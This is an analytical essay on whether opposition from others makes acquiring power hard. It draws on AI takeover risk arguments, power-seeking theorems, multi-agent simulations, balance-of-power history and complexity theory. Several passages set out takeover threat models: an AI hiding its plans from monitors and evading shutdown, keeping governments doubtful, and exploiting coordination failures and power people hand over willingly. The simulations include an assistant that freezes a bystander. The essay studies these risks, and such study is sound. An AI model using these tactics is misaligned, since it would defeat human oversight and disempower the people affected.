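# Adversarial opposition as the distinguishing difficulty of acquiring power

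## The claim that opposition is what makes power hard to acquire

Some writers think power is hard to acquire mainly because other people oppose the attempt. This claim bears on much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence, which concerns takeover, an attempt by an AI system or group of systems to gain lasting control over humanity without its consent. A takeover would be a long project, and AI systems already complete increasingly long projects in programming and research. These writers doubt that a system able to finish a year of useful engineering could therefore also carry out a year-long plan to seize power. Engineers mostly work on problems that don't react to them, whereas anyone who seeks power has to deal with people who don't want them to have it and will try to stop them. In these writers' view, a system could be very good at useful work but bad at overcoming opposition.

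In this debate, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever one's goals are. Money, computing hardware, legal authority, weapons and other people's trust all count as power.

### Why an AI system might seek power, and what that leaves open

The usual reason for expecting capable AI agents to seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same few things help with almost any goal. A system built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess both do better with more computing power and worse if somebody switches them off. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists survival, unchanged objectives, better cognition,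 better technology and more resources as such intermediate goals, and adds that power is useful for accomplishing objectives almost by definition.

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the thesis, points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that it conflates two claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue it. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe needs a further claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that, "if successful", would permanently disempower humanity. Neither side's arguments about motives can settle whether agents would succeed, because an agent might find power useful and pursue it but lack the skill to get it.

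Opposition can also affect an agent's motive for seeking power. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It might keep acquiring resources forever to check and re-check its count, provided that doing so had no relevant cost. If other people fight back, there is a cost. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses an objection that makes the same point: for most final goals, trying to disempower humanity has expected costs as well as expected benefits. Carlsmith published a framework in 2024 for how an agent might weigh the two. Even if an agent decides to try, there is still the question of whether it has the skill to succeed.

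### Two projects of a year each

Suppose a team of chemists spends a year designing a drug, and a group of investors spends a year trying to take control of a company against its board's wishes.

The chemists run into many problems, such as toxic compounds, syntheses that yield too little product, and promising results that won't repeat. But none of these problems arises because the chemists are trying to avoid it. What they learn is still true months later, and they can ask strangers for advice and leave their plans in plain view. When an experiment fails, they lose some time and money but are otherwise no worse placed for the next one.

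The investors face directors who read the share register. Once the directors suspect a bid, they can look for a friendlier buyer, issue new shares to dilute the investors' stake, go to court, or win over the other shareholders. Anything the investors learned about the board in March, they learned before it knew of them. Even a step that goes to plan can hurt them, since buying shares brings them closer to control but also reveals who is buying.

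The chemists face passive obstacles, which, like a hard proof or bad weather, do not respond to the planner's intentions. The board is an opponent, an agent that wants the plan to fail and chooses its actions accordingly. A task is adversarial if success depends on beating at least one opponent, and cooperative if everyone involved wants it to succeed or doesn't care. The distinction is clear enough to be useful, though few real projects fit entirely on one side. A drug company, for example, has rivals. Carlsmith also mentions pathogens and computer viruses as intermediate cases, since they are under strong pressure to spread but lack the intelligence of an agent that intends to.

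The literature on AI risk usually draws this contrast with the roles reversed, treating the AI system as the opponent and humans as the planners. Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stay where it is, whereas a power-seeking AI system would be trying to defeat the people containing it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same observation about technologies in general, which do not actively resist attempts to limit the damage they do. But the reasoning works in either direction. If an AI system's agency makes it harder to contain than a leaking reactor, human agency should make human institutions harder to capture than a genome is to sequence. How much harder depends on which side is more capable, which this argument does not establish.

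Opponents make trouble in roughly three ways: they adapt, they investigate, and they retaliate.

An adaptive opponent changes its behaviour in response to what the planner does. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to block the way into their room. The seekers then learned to get in with a ramp, so the same barricade no longer kept them out. In response, the hiders learned to fetch the ramp first and lock it inside the room. The ramp was worth controlling only because the seekers could use it.

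Investigation means looking for the plan before it is finished. Carlsmith expects governments, banks, laboratories and computing centres to have many kinds of monitoring, and notes that large scientific or manufacturing efforts need infrastructure that people tend to notice. So a planner with something to hide must choose each step partly for how it will look to others, a constraint the chemists never face.

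Opponents may retaliate once they discover an attempt to gain power. They might shut down or retrain an AI system that they catch opening a secret account. After something worse, Carlsmith suggests, they might recall products, pass laws, sign international agreements or ban a whole class of systems. A planner that provokes retaliation may not get another attempt, and neither may others like it, whereas the chemists can run another experiment after one fails.

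### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that opposition makes power hard to acquire may mean a weak, a middle or a strong version of the claim.

The weak claim is that anyone trying to acquire great power usually faces opponents. This is close to common sense, and not much about AI risk follows from it, except that a takeover scenario has to include what humans do as well as what the AI does. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require anyone who proposes a scenario in which an AI system adapts successfully to human resistance to explain why it would have the abilities to do so. Evidence that great power often changes hands without a fight would count against the weak claim. This possibility is not far-fetched. Carlsmith allows that a misaligned system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, through selling people things they want, and Sienicki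 and Sienicki describe humans gradually losing control through delegation, with no decisive incident. If power mostly changes hands in these ways, the stronger claims might be true but would not describe the main route to power.

The middle claim is that opponents make a plan harder than its length suggests, possibly because they make mistakes harder to recover from. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. In a laboratory this hardly matters, because the worker notices and fixes most mistakes. But if an opponent can turn any mistake into defeat, the chance of success is about 37%.

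If the middle claim is right, people should not infer a system's chance of takeover directly from its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system with a one-year horizon on useful work might manage only a much shorter plan against resistance. That would delay the danger, but general progress would eventually make up the difference, so the claim affects estimates of when takeover could happen and how likely it is more than whether there is a danger at all. The claim can be tested by comparing success rates on tasks of equal length that differ only in whether an opponent is present, and it is false if the rates are about equal.

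"Length", however, can mean either the number of steps or the time a skilled person would need. If a hostile bid takes skilled investors a year because the board resists, then a measure of human time already includes much of the difficulty that opposition adds. The middle claim is therefore more plausible when length is measured in steps than in hours, and anyone who reports a large effect should say which measure they used.

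The strong claim is that beating opponents takes a different kind of ability, so skill at long useful tasks does not carry over. If so, a system might do ten years' worth of chemistry without becoming any better at outmanoeuvring a board of directors. This would be very reassuring in one respect, because a system's scores on long technical tasks would be weak evidence that it could take over. But the missing ability could come from narrow training in negotiation, hacking or war games, and evaluators who watched only the technical scores would miss it. The strong claim would be refuted if systems that learned mostly from cooperative work got better at beating opponents about as fast as they got better at that work. The middle claim could still hold, since a task can be harder without being different in kind.

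Most existing accounts of AI risk do not take a side on this claim. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that outperform the best humans on some set of tasks that confer power. He lists scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion, so a system that excelled at research alone could qualify. Carlsmith acknowledges that his definition includes systems that might not be very threatening, but if the strong claim is true, his list contains two quite different sorts of skill, and it matters a great deal which ones a system has. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) leans against the claim, counting better long-term planning among the things that could add to the risk of losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki separate "strategic competence", the ability to anticipate and adapt to other agents, from the ability to solve technical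 problems, but they add that the two may overlap, which is much weaker than saying that one does not carry over to the other.

### Where the claim comes from

Hardly anyone argues for the claim on its own. It tends to turn up as one step in a longer argument about something else.

In Carlsmith's report, the claim that opposition makes power hard to acquire comes between his fourth premise, that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended, high-impact ways, and his fifth, that this will scale to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans. He calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". The main obstacle is what he calls correction, in which people notice the behaviour and prevent it from succeeding. He holds that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's absolute capability, and that the opposition will differ from that of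 2021 because defenders will have AI tools too. A system that is a skilled hacker by today's standards might do badly against the defences of its own time, and one that outperforms every individual human might still lose to large organisations with good technology.

Carlsmith does not think opposition makes us safe. Capabilities could rise too fast for institutions to learn from early failures, people might fix the visible behaviour without changing the underlying objectives, and a system could wait to misbehave until resistance had weakened. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He treats opposition as a reason for a lower estimate than he would otherwise give. He relies on the weak claim and something like the middle one, but his argument does not need the strong one.

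AI Impacts' sceptical essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* argues that intelligence helps an agent gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness, and an AI system may be short of all of them. It adds that the value of a given level of skill in a contest depends on the opponent's level, so little changes if both sides improve together: superb AI prosecutors meet superb AI defence lawyers, and better advertising meets better resistance to advertising. (Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists, have made a related case about the limits of superior planning.) That supports the middle claim as long as the sides stay roughly matched. It isn't reassuring if they don't, because extra skill in a contest keeps helping as long as there is someone to beat. AI Impacts also imagines a world in which AI agents have their clearest advantage over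 humans with AI tools in fast-changing strategic situations, while tools are enough for most advanced science. This is awkward for the strong claim, which would lead one to expect nearly the reverse.

The closest argument to the strong claim comes from outside the debate about AI risk. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, gives "adversarial co-evolution" as one of five reasons why some work that people do entirely on computers resists automation. When intelligent agents keep adapting to exploit an AI system's behaviour, every solution changes the problem, and Li argues that this is a property of the task that larger models and more data will not remove. Li draws largely on research on spam, fraud and intrusion detection, where a filter starts to lose accuracy once people have a reason to get around it.

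This seems to prove less than Li wants. Li's first example of a task that AI handles well is classifying emails as spam, which is as adversarial as anything on the list. Apparently a filter can remain useful even if spammers eventually beat every version of it, as long as someone keeps retraining it. Applying the argument to takeover raises a further problem, because the AI system in these cases is defending. Li cites the standard result from the economics of security that defenders must protect everything while an attacker needs to succeed only once, and an AI system trying to gain power would often be the attacker.

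In May 2026 David Rein, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, drew a distinction that points the other way, between finding flaws in software and acting in a live adversarial setting where no mistake is allowed. A month earlier Anthropic had announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, later judged from the public evidence that it was a major advance in developing exploits, the inputs that turn a weakness in a program into a way of attacking it.

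Active opposition does differ from a passive obstacle. A model can try ten thousand inputs against a program on a researcher's own machine, and the first 9,999 failures use only computing time. An intruder in a network that people are watching may give itself away with its first failure. The same is true of AI agents working without permission inside the company that built them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report as finding that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment". That finding is about starting a deployment, which is different from keeping one going while people look for it.

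An attacker needs only one success if the defenders don't notice failed attempts or can't do anything about them before the next one. If the defenders do notice and can respond in time, the attacker can't afford a single error.

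## When the pursuit of power meets opponents

An intruder in a well-watched network is in trouble only because somebody is watching. If the weak claim is right, somebody usually will be, because anyone trying to acquire great power usually faces opponents. Whether the claim holds depends on the kind of power, since an agent can gain some kinds without anyone else losing any.

### Power that others must lack

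Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the ability to influence how likely various outcomes are. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives every final outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. In the simplest version of his definition, an agent gains power when it can get every lottery it could get before and some new ones. For example, someone who could only toss a coin between tea and coffee gains power if they can now also choose either one outright.

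This definition doesn't require anyone else to lose anything. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the others would defer. Each friend therefore has what Tarsney calls absolute power over the pizza, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and they all have it at the same time.

Now suppose that one friend wants anchovies, another can't stand them, and neither will give way. The first can be sure of getting anchovies only if the second can't stop the order. Power of this sort is rivalrous, meaning that one agent can have it only if others lack the power to prevent its use. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. He leaves it to others to work out formally when this makes disempowering other agents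 a useful goal.

Even among the deferential friends, each one's power depends on the others continuing to defer. If one friend orders anchovies every week, the others may stop deferring. So an agent that relies on other people's deference has some reason to remove their ability to refuse, and those people have some reason to resist, even if they have been happy with all the agent's choices so far.

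Two agents who disagree and won't defer can't both have absolute power. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that have a good chance of getting it. He is much less sure about a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for that much power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, he says, we may be able to infer relatively little about what AI agents will do from the general usefulness of power. His decision trees represent everything outside the agent's control as a chance event with a fixed probability, so they leave out the other people who make that world risky.

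### A theorem about an agent on its own

The same is true of the best-known mathematical argument that AI agents will seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies a single agent in a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. A reward function, representing the agent's goal, gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

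Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across the many goals it might have:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn at random, and $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that an agent with that goal would collect by acting perfectly from state $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

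Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

Turner and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions, if one action leads to a copy of all the options another action offers, plus others, the first action is optimal for at least as many goals as the second. They count goals by shuffling which states carry which rewards. A shut-down agent has only one option left, so in many environments avoiding shutdown is better for most goals.

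Such a model can include other people only as part of the environment. One of Turner and colleagues' examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. In the model, the ghosts follow fixed rules and never change them to counter the player's strategy, so an agent that knows the rules can plan around them.

Turner and colleagues address harm to other agents only in the discussion at the end of the paper, where they conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents disempower others. They write that such agents would generally stop us from deactivating them "if physically possible". Whether it is possible depends on what people do about it, which the theorem doesn't cover.

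Thorstad objects that the conjecture comes "without extended argument". He also reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering humans might close off options, because it could leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that likes to keep its options open therefore might or might not leave people alone, depending on how useful or dangerous they are to it.

### Adding a second agent

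Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, add a second agent to this kind of model. Their two agents, a "human" and an "AI", move around small grids. The human first learns the best way to pursue its goal while the AI moves at random. The experimenters then freeze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn its best response. Repeating this for many pairs of goals gives the average value of each combination of positions to each agent, a two-agent version of Turner and colleagues' measure.

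On a three-by-three grid, a human agent and an AI agent with identical goals had the same power in all 81 combinations of positions. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their power was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The human had the most power when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The conflict disappeared only when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2.

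Harris and simonsdsuo also tried a larger maze, where they could forbid the agents from occupying the same cell. This rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both did badly when next to each other and so preferred to keep apart, but it worsened the conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI now had the most power in positions where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, an option that became valuable rather abruptly once the AI planned far enough ahead.

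These results suggest that power can be rivalrous even when the agents' goals are unrelated. But the way the experimenters generate goals probably exaggerates the effect. Every combination of positions gets its own random reward, so each agent's reward depends on where the other one stands as well as where it stands itself. Most people don't care about most of what their neighbours do, so they would presumably have less to fight over.

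The human in these experiments never fights back, either. It keeps the habits it learned when the AI was harmless. Harris and simonsdsuo chose this set-up partly because power is harder to define when both agents keep adjusting to each other. The natural thing to look for in that case is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither agent would gain by changing only its own. But there can be several equilibria, and an agent's power would depend on which one they reached.

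Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, let both agents seek power at once. They use a different measure, empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can affect its own future. In one simulation, an elastic tendon connects the tips of two pendulums, and each pendulum has a motor that it uses to gain control over its own angle. If one pendulum's motor is much stronger, that pendulum tends to swing upright and stay there while the tendon holds the other down. If the motors are about equally strong, both pendulums can get upright, though each usually has less control than a dominant one would.

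The same researchers simulated a flock of 125 agents. Under the usual rules for such models, each agent turns to match its neighbours' direction, and all of them lose control over their own direction as the flock lines up. When every agent instead tried to keep control of its own heading, the flock split into two streams going opposite ways, and average empowerment stayed much higher. Power is therefore not always rivalrous, since agents that all seek it can sometimes have more on average than agents that all conform.

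An agent can also lose power when no one is trying to take it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one user on a five-by-five grid that also contained a bystander with goals of its own. They tested 400 random layouts with two training objectives and four sets of abilities. In between 27% and 96% of cases, the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have.

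The figure ranged from 27%, when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, to 96%, when it worked out the user's goal and helped to reach it. In both cases, the assistant could move any box and briefly freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the second assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze it to stop them. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant did not free it because the user never needed to go there. An assistant that valued both people's empowerment equally left the bystander much better off, but the user collected less reward.

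Yang and colleagues' bystander follows a fixed navigation rule, and they leave adaptive bystanders to later work. The weaker pendulum does push back, but no agent in any of these models recognises a rival's plan and tries to spoil it. The models are evidence that power is often rivalrous, which gives the losers a reason to resist, but not that the losers do resist.

### When people resist

States provide the longest record of whether opponents resist a growing power. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the most influential version of balance-of-power theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each must look after its own survival. When one grows strong enough to threaten the others, they build up their own forces or form alliances against it. States that are free to choose tend to join the weaker side,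 because the stronger side might turn on them afterwards. Waltz expected balances of power to form repeatedly, whether or not anyone was aiming for one.

He contrasted this with a contest for the leadership of a political party, where the losers tend to support the winner because losing doesn't endanger them. It is unclear which of these an AI system's rise would resemble. Governments would have Waltz's reasons to resist if they thought their survival was at stake, but they might well want to be on the winning side if they thought they were only choosing which technology to back.

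Work on balance-of-power theory had relied heavily on modern Europe, where no state managed to conquer all the others. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues looked at eight cases from other times and places, covering more than two thousand years, and found no general tendency towards balance. Balancing often failed, and Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin all came to dominate the states around them.

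This result is a problem for Waltz but not for the weak claim. The neighbours of Rome and Qin fought them, often separately, and lost. The history of conquest therefore supports the view that people who seek great power usually meet opponents, but it gives much less support to the hope that the opponents will win. It is also a biased sample, because chroniclers write about wars and few bids for power are as visible as a conqueror's army.

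Resisters may fail to combine because each gains if the others do the fighting. Suppose five states face a conqueror, and stopping it would be worth 10 to each of them. Each state that sends its army raises the chance of stopping the conqueror by 15 percentage points but loses 3 by doing so. Each army is worth 7.5 to the five states together but only 1.5 to the state that sends it, so each state does better by staying at home. If all five stay at home, none of them gains anything, whereas each would gain 4.5 on average if all five sent their armies.

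A conqueror can make this problem worse by offering one state a separate peace while attacking another. The state that accepts may well know that its turn is coming, but it gains some time, and it can't be sure that the others would have helped it.

One reply is that almost everyone would lose if AI took over and humanity lost control of its future for good, whereas in most wars and revolutions some people expect to do well whichever side wins. People who would never unite against an ordinary conqueror might therefore unite against this. The arithmetic partly supports this reply. If stopping the conqueror is worth 100 to each state instead of 10, then sending an army is worth 15 to the state that sends it, five times what that state gives up by sending it. Each state would fight for selfish reasons, without needing to trust the others.

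That works only if the states know what they are facing. If each government puts the chance that the danger is real at one in ten, the expected value of stopping it drops from 100 back to 10, and again none of them acts. Governments are likely to be most doubtful early on, when resistance would be easiest. A system trying to take over would have reason to keep them doubtful, or to persuade a few of them that they would be among the winners.

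Revolutions show that people can move very quickly from tolerating something to fighting it once they see a chance to act together and win. But governments have been slow to cooperate on climate change, which also threatens a great many people. A shared danger makes a united response more likely, though it would be rash to rely on one.

### Power that people hand over

Many people gain power without having to beat anybody. Thorstad observes that most people pursue money and other kinds of power at times, that far fewer pursue great power in ways that seriously harm others, and that very few seek control over the whole world. He gives the example of hoping to receive his monthly pay. His employer doesn't resist paying him, because it wants his work. Trade can also leave both buyer and seller able to do things they couldn't do before, although a competitor may be worse off. Someone who lets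 an AI agent manage a calendar or a bank account also gives it power willingly, to save trouble.

In Shah and colleagues' simulations, a pendulum too weak to get upright by itself could often do so when a second pendulum used its motor to help. In a flock of a hundred, all the other agents worked to increase one leader's control over its heading. The leader gained control, but the others gave up some freedom to choose their own direction. So agents can lose some of their own power by helping another gain it, even when no one resists.

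Elected office is a mixed case. Candidates face determined opponents who investigate them and adapt to what they do, but the rules confine this opposition to the campaign. After the count, the losers usually accept the result, and the winner gains control of a government and an army that no candidate could have seized by force.

People accept these arrangements partly because they can reverse them. Employers can dismiss staff, voters get another election, and the owner of a bank account can change the password. An AI system might gain a great deal of power without serious opposition, so long as people believed they could take it back. A takeover aims at lasting control without consent, so people would probably start resisting when the system tried to make its power permanent.

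That moment might never come. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions will need people less, and people will have less influence over them, even if they keep their right to vote. Each replacement makes sense to the company or government that makes it, and those that refuse may fall behind their competitors. People could eventually be unable to take back the control they handed over.

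Many people would object, beginning with those who lost their jobs, but they would have no plan or planner to oppose. They would also have the same problem as the five states, because a company that refused to replace its workers would bear the whole cost and get very little of the benefit. They would be like the bystander in the corner of Yang and colleagues' grid, whom the assistant was not trying to harm.

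A slow handover leaves more time to object than a sudden attack would, and it needn't end badly. People may gain power by delegating to systems that reliably do what they ask, much as each of the deferential friends can rely on the others to do what they ask. The danger is that the systems, or the institutions that run on them, will stop doing what people ask when people can no longer make them.

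The weak claim therefore holds for only some routes to power. An agent that seeks rivalrous power can expect opponents if the losers notice in time and still have the means to resist. It may meet hardly any if it instead accepts power that people freely give it, and nothing in the evidence suggests that power gained this way must be small.

Gifts would also help a system that did intend to take over, because it would have less to win by fighting. The worker in the earlier example gets 99% of steps right and has a hundred to complete, and any mistake means defeat. If people willingly help with sixty of the steps and overlook any mistakes in them, only forty contested steps are left, and the chance of success rises from about 37% to about 67%.

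## Planning against an opponent compared with planning of the same length without one

That 67% assumes the worker gets each contested step right 99% of the time, the same rate as when nobody is resisting. This may be too generous, because an opponent can also make it harder to work out the right step. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, has exact results on planning with and without an opponent. If planning against an opponent is harder in kind, and not just in degree, those results should show it.

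### Forty moves, alone and against someone

The solution to a 40-move puzzle with three options at each move is a single list of 40 moves. Anyone can check the list by playing it through.

Now suppose an opponent makes every second move. The planner chooses only 20 moves but can't list them in advance, because the best choice each time depends on the opponent's last move. The opponent has three replies at each of 20 turns, so a plan that is certain to win must cover $3^{20}$ lines of play, about 3.5 billion. Doubling the length to 80 moves only doubles the list of moves that solves a puzzle, but it raises the number of lines a winning plan must cover to about 12 billion billion.

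The 40 moves can go $3^{40}$ ways with or without an opponent, but an opponent changes how many of those ways the planner has to consider. Someone working on the puzzle can stop at the first sequence that works, and a good hunch may lead there quickly. Against an opponent, finding one winning sequence proves very little, because the opponent may not make the moves it requires.

Logicians write the difference with two symbols, ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". If each $x$ is a move by the planner, the puzzle has a solution when

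$$\exists x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\exists x_{40}:\ \text{the planner succeeds.}$$

If each $y$ is a reply by the opponent, the planner can force a win when

$$\exists x_1\,\forall y_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall y_2\cdots\exists x_{20}\,\forall y_{20}:\ \text{the planner succeeds.}$$

There is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on to the end.

The standard way to find such a plan is minimax. The planner scores every possible final position by how good it is for them, then works backwards. On the planner's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position they can move to. On the opponent's turn, it is worth as much as the worst position for the planner that the opponent can move to. For example, if move A leads to a score of 10, 9 or 2, depending on the opponent's reply, and move B leads to 5, 5 or 4, then A is worth 2 and B is worth 4, so the planner should choose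 B. If the replies were random, A would be better, averaging 7 against about 4.7.

A plan that covers billions of lines of play may be short enough to memorise. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Demaine and Hearn's survey of what is known about the difficulty of games, describes the theory behind a simple winning rule. The player writes each heap as a sum of different powers of two, and always leaves every power appearing an even number of times across the heaps. Heaps of 3, 5 and 7 are 2+1, 4+1 and 4+2+1, so only the number 1 appears an odd number of times. Taking one object from the heap of 7 removes one of the three 1s, and a player who keeps following the rule from there will win whatever the other does.

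### What an opponent adds

For most interesting games, nobody has found a rule like this, and much of complexity theory is about whether one could exist. Theorists sort problems into classes by how much time or memory the hardest cases need as the problem grows, for instance from a board with 8 squares a side to one with 80.

P, the easiest class relevant here, contains the problems that can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, though perhaps not quick to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A proposed group is easy to check, but nobody knows a significantly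 faster way to find one than trying all the groups.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Minimax on a game of limited length is in this class because the computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the memory for the next. EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, for example by doubling with each added unit. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be so long that checking one takes exponential time. Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it is one of the hardest problems in it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for the whole class.

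In *Constraint Logic*, Demaine and Hearn show what an opponent adds by keeping the game almost the same and changing the number of players. The board is a network of arrows. A move reverses one arrow, provided that enough arrows still point into each junction, and the aim is to reverse one particular arrow. If players can reverse each arrow only once, the game has a limited length, and the one-player version is NP-complete while the two-player version is PSPACE-complete. If players can reverse arrows as often as they like, the one-player version is PSPACE-complete and the two-player version is EXPTIME-complete.

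Familiar games follow the same pattern. Peg Solitaire, in which every jump removes a peg, is NP-complete. Hex and Othello, in which every move fills part of the board, are PSPACE-complete. Sokoban, a one-player game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, has no limit on the number of moves and is also PSPACE-complete. Chess and checkers, which have two players and no such limit, are EXPTIME-complete.

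Adding an opponent therefore moves a problem up one class, whether or not its length is limited. But removing the limit from a puzzle moves it up to the same class as adding an opponent and keeping the limit. By this measure, a puzzle that may need an enormous number of moves is as hard as a much shorter game against an opponent. This fits the middle claim, which is about plans of equal length, but it makes opposition look less distinctive, because extra length can add as much difficulty.

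Having more opponents doesn't make planning harder as long as nobody has hidden information, because the planner can assume that all the others have joined forces and treat them as one opponent. This assumption is pessimistic, since real opponents often fail to join forces. The five states facing a conqueror, for example, failed to do so.

### Which of the gaps are real

Nobody has proved that NP differs from PSPACE, or that PSPACE differs from EXPTIME, so these classes do not prove that games are harder than puzzles. Both pairs could in principle turn out to be equal, and then adding an opponent would not move these problems into a harder class.

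No published proof separates NP from PSPACE, although AI systems have settled several famous questions in this field during 2026. In October OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast method can approximate the answers to hard problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) judged that none of the results brought an answer to P versus NP any closer. On 3 December the same blog still listed P versus NP as open and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The closest result to a separation of NP from PSPACE is in samueleverett01's *bss-permanent-separations*, a mostly AI-written set of computer-checked proofs, which establishes the counterpart for idealised machines that calculate with real numbers.

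Theorists have proved that P differs from EXPTIME and that NP differs from NEXP. The first result means that any method for playing chess perfectly on boards of every size needs exponential time. Demaine and Hearn call results like this some of the few true lower bounds in the field. Nearly all theorists expect the other classes to differ too, though this hasn't been proved, and Demaine and Hearn consider it even less likely that P equals PSPACE than that P equals NP. Games are therefore probably harder than puzzles, but this conclusion rests on a widely shared belief.

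### Planning without an enemy can be just as hard

Comparing a game with a puzzle also exaggerates how special opposition is, because useful work is seldom much like a puzzle. The chemists in the earlier example can't list their next 40 steps either, since an experiment may come out in several ways and the next step depends on the result. The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou studied this kind of planning in *Games Against Nature* (1985), replacing the opponent's moves with random ones. Deciding whether the planner has a strategy that succeeds more often than not is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding who can win a two-player game of limited length.

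In the 40-move example, if dice chose every second move instead of an opponent, a full plan would still need a response to every possible series of throws, and there are as many of these as there were series of replies. Much of the added difficulty of planning against an opponent therefore comes from not knowing what will happen next, rather than from the opposition itself.

The classes don't capture how much more a single gap in a plan can matter against an opponent. A plan that deals correctly with all but one of the 3.5 billion lines will fail about once in 3.5 billion attempts against fair dice, but every time against an opponent who knows about the gap. A plan is also much easier to test against chance. Ten thousand trial runs will usually show its success rate to within a percentage point, but the same number of runs against random replies could easily miss a gap that a good opponent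 would find.

Partners who want exactly the same thing can have an even harder problem if they see different things and can't talk while they act, such as two robots pushing a box. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows that finding the best joint plan for even two such partners is NEXP-complete.

The proof turns a tiling problem into a task for two partners. There is a huge square floor and a set of tile types, with rules about which types may lie next to each other. Two positions on the floor are picked at random, and each partner learns only one of them. Each partner then names a tile. They lose if the two positions are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or if the positions are the same and the tiles differ. Since neither partner knows the other's position, they can be sure of success only if they agreed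 beforehand on a correct tiling for the whole floor. For a floor about a million tiles wide, the task takes only about 80 steps, but the partners need a plan for about a trillion tiles.

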